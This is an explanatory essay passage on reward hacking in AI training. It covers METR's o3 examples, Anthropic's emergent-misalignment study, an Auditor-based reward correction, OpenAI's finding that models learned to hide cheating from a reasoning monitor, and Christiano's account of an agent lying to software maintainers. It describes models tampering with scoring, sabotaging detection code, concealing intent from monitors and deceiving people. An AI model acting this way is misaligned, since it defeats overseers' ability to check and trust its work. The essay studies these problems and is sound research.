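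Training can reinforce cheating faster on hard tasks, where honest attempts earn less reward. As a simple model, suppose each round of training multiplies a strategy's relative probability by e raised to its average reward, and a model starts out cheating in one attempt in 1,000. Cheating always earns 1 point, and an honest attempt earns 1 point only if it succeeds. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, cheating becomes the more common strategy after nine rounds. If they succeed 95% of the time, it takes about 140. Developers want to train models on tasks the models can't yet do, where cheating has the greatest advantage.

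Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the model exploits.

| What the model exploits | Example | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Long, polite or flattering answers | Human or AI preferences |
| Shortcuts in reasoning | A right answer with invented reasoning | Checkable mathematics, questions about images |
| The evaluator | Text that sways an AI judge, or concealed errors | AI judges and learned reward models |
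| The environment | Rewriting the tests or tampering with logs | Agents that use software tools |

They expect models to progress down this table as they become more capable. That seems plausible for deceiving a judge, but tampering with the environment may depend more on access than on ability. For example, one of the simple evolved programs collected by Lehman and colleagues got a perfect score by deleting the files it was supposed to match.

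### A faster program that wasn't

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which gave several examples from o3, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the running software for the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the function the scoring program needed to measure the time correctly.

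METR found such hacks in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at its general software tasks, but in 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that the rates might differ partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated every time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour fitted what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten cases. Instructions to solve the task in the intended way had little effect on how often it cheated.

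As in the boat race, the goal was narrow, so the complexity of human values doesn't explain the failure. METR did not vary the strength of optimization, so its evaluation can't show at what point o3's training began to favour cheating. METR also could not see which rewards OpenAI had used. It found that hacks occurred in finished models, and were common in some settings and rare in others.

### What else a model learns by cheating

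In all these cases, the harm was confined to the task. A November 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, suggested that it could spread. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with the exit code that signals success. They then trained the model on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude and knew to be vulnerable to such tricks.

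At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to programming rewards. It reasoned about hiding its real goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the RLHF training, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

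The researchers then repeated the training with an extra instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on almost every task it could, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%. They suggested that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training it to cheat against the developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to behave badly. They thought this association was weaker when the developers had permitted the cheating.

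The robustness claim alone does not predict this result. The graders rewarded passing tests, not sabotage. Rewards and cheating rates were also almost the same with and without the extra instruction, so the rewards alone can't explain how the models turned out. A flawed reward may therefore do more damage than the exploit itself, but developers may be able to prevent some of that damage without fixing the reward.

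MacDiarmid and colleagues designed their experiment to produce cheating, by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so it does not measure how often ordinary training has such effects. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a smaller result consistent with theirs in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a model to exploit programming rewards and found that its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although it had received no reward for sycophancy. Sycophancy rose faster once the model had little left to gain from cheating on the programming tasks.

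### Does a trained model want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned a common assumption behind much of this worry, that a trained agent would seek the highest possible reward. He pointed out that in the usual algorithms, reward determines how training changes the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. An agent can be trained this way without representing the reward or seeking it.

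Suppose developers reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later discovers that it could get more reward by seizing the button that controls its reward, it has no particular reason to do so, because it has never been rewarded for that. Likewise, a person who knows that a drug would cause intense pleasure may choose not to take it.

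In a second essay that December, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argued that designing a reward to withstand unlimited search is extremely hard and unnecessary. On this view, a reward has to teach good lessons from the situations that arise in training. Hibbard's recognizer might have given an enormous score to molecular smiley faces, but that error would not have affected what the machine learned if the machine never made such faces during training.

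If Turner is right, the theorems about unlimited maximization describe a kind of system that developers may never build. But a reward must still withstand whatever search happens during training, because training reinforces answers that the reward scores too highly, whether or not the model is aiming for a high score. This happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The search reaches more errors in the reward as models learn to try more inventive strategies.

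Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a different reply in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that if human graders make systematic mistakes, a model that works out what they will reward can outscore an honest one. Training would then favour the model that predicts the graders, so a model could come to care about its score even though reward does not automatically become a goal. Turner had allowed that some agents might come to care about reward, but denied that this happened by default.

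The later experiments support parts of both positions. Anthropic's extra instruction changed what a model learned from nearly the same rewards and the same cheating, which fits Turner's view that how a reward shapes a system depends on the circumstances. METR's example fits Cotra's reply better, because o3 investigated how the scoring program worked and acted on what it found. That doesn't prove that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, since it might have learned that completing a task means beating the scoring program. Either kind of model will look for errors in the scoring program when it gets a new task.

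### Better graders

Other critics accept that models exploit their rewards but regard the problem as ordinary engineering. Most known hacks are easy to recognize once somebody looks at the code, and developers can then fix the grader. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts and loopholes in tasks particularly susceptible to them.

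Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on inner alignment and works at Anthropic, largely shared this view of existing hacks. In his November 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he counted reward hacking among the "easily detectable behavioral issues". He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and would probably have trusted the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person. He expected the hard part to come later, when people have to oversee systems more capable than themselves and can no longer tell whether the systems' work is good.

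Beigi and colleagues tested how much a better grader can achieve now. They trained one model, the *Hacker*, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrated. They trained another network, the *Auditor*, to recognize these answers from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also gained reward for evading the Auditor, so each had to keep up with the other. Afterwards, they used the Auditor to adjust the reward in ordinary RLHF:

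adjusted reward = original reward × A^γ

A is the Auditor's estimated probability that an answer is genuine, and γ determines how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 1, an answer that scores 8 but has a 10% chance of being genuine gets 0.8. An answer that scores 5 and has a 90% chance gets 4.5, so it now ranks higher.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model. The first two columns of figures show how often the model cheated on programming tasks and how often its first attempt passed tests it had not seen.

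| Training | Cheating on code | Passing unseen tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% |

Ordinary RLHF made the model cheat far more often but also improved its programming, so this result is weaker evidence for the robustness claim than the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The KL penalty reduced cheating and sycophancy but lost some of the benefit of RLHF. The Auditor did much better on both counts. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which is closer to patching the grader, reduced cheating only to 32.3%.

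These results support the view that better graders can solve the problem. Still, the model cheated almost five times as often with the Auditor as it had before RLHF. The Auditor also stayed fixed during the final training. Beigi and colleagues argued that training against the Hacker had prepared it for the weaker pressure of ordinary RLHF, but a much more capable model might find tricks that the Hacker never tried. Training the Auditor also required an independent measure of quality, which developers don't have for work that nobody can check.

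A model can learn to evade a grader that catches hacks. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks. The model often wrote openly about its plans in its reasoning, so another language model could detect the cheating by reading it. When the researchers penalized the model for writing about cheating, it initially cheated less. With enough training, it went on cheating but no longer mentioned it. Training the model to satisfy the monitor had made the monitor less useful, so the researchers advised developers not to apply strong optimization directly to a model's written reasoning.

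This seriously weakens the claim that hacks can be fixed because they are visible. The problem doesn't arise when a change to the grader closes a loophole completely, because there is then no hack to hide. But if the change only makes cheating harder to see, developers may think they have stopped it. The rate of detected hacks can fall because models cheat less or because they avoid detection better, and developers need an independent check to know which.

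### Christiano in November 2026

By November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, headed the non-profit Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. That month he gave three lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

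*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Christiano and Hinton described RLHF as a temporary band-aid. They argued that training gives an AI an incentive to score well but does not teach it to want to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By his account, a Claude agent given a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, the agent lied to them and created a fake user to make the request seem reasonable. It was using people's trust to complete its task, much as o3 had used the scoring program. The example does not establish that RLHF caused the behaviour.

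In one of the lectures, Christiano warned that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, developers cannot treat good behaviour in a test as sufficient evidence that a better grader has worked.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced an interview by summarizing Christiano's views on the plan for alignment, which was to make a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. According to this summary, Christiano thought that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would work out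 a solution themselves while they were rapidly improving AI.

That leaves little time if progress is fast. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In Toronto he recommended slowing down immediately and not training bigger models until developers and governments had better ways to stop.
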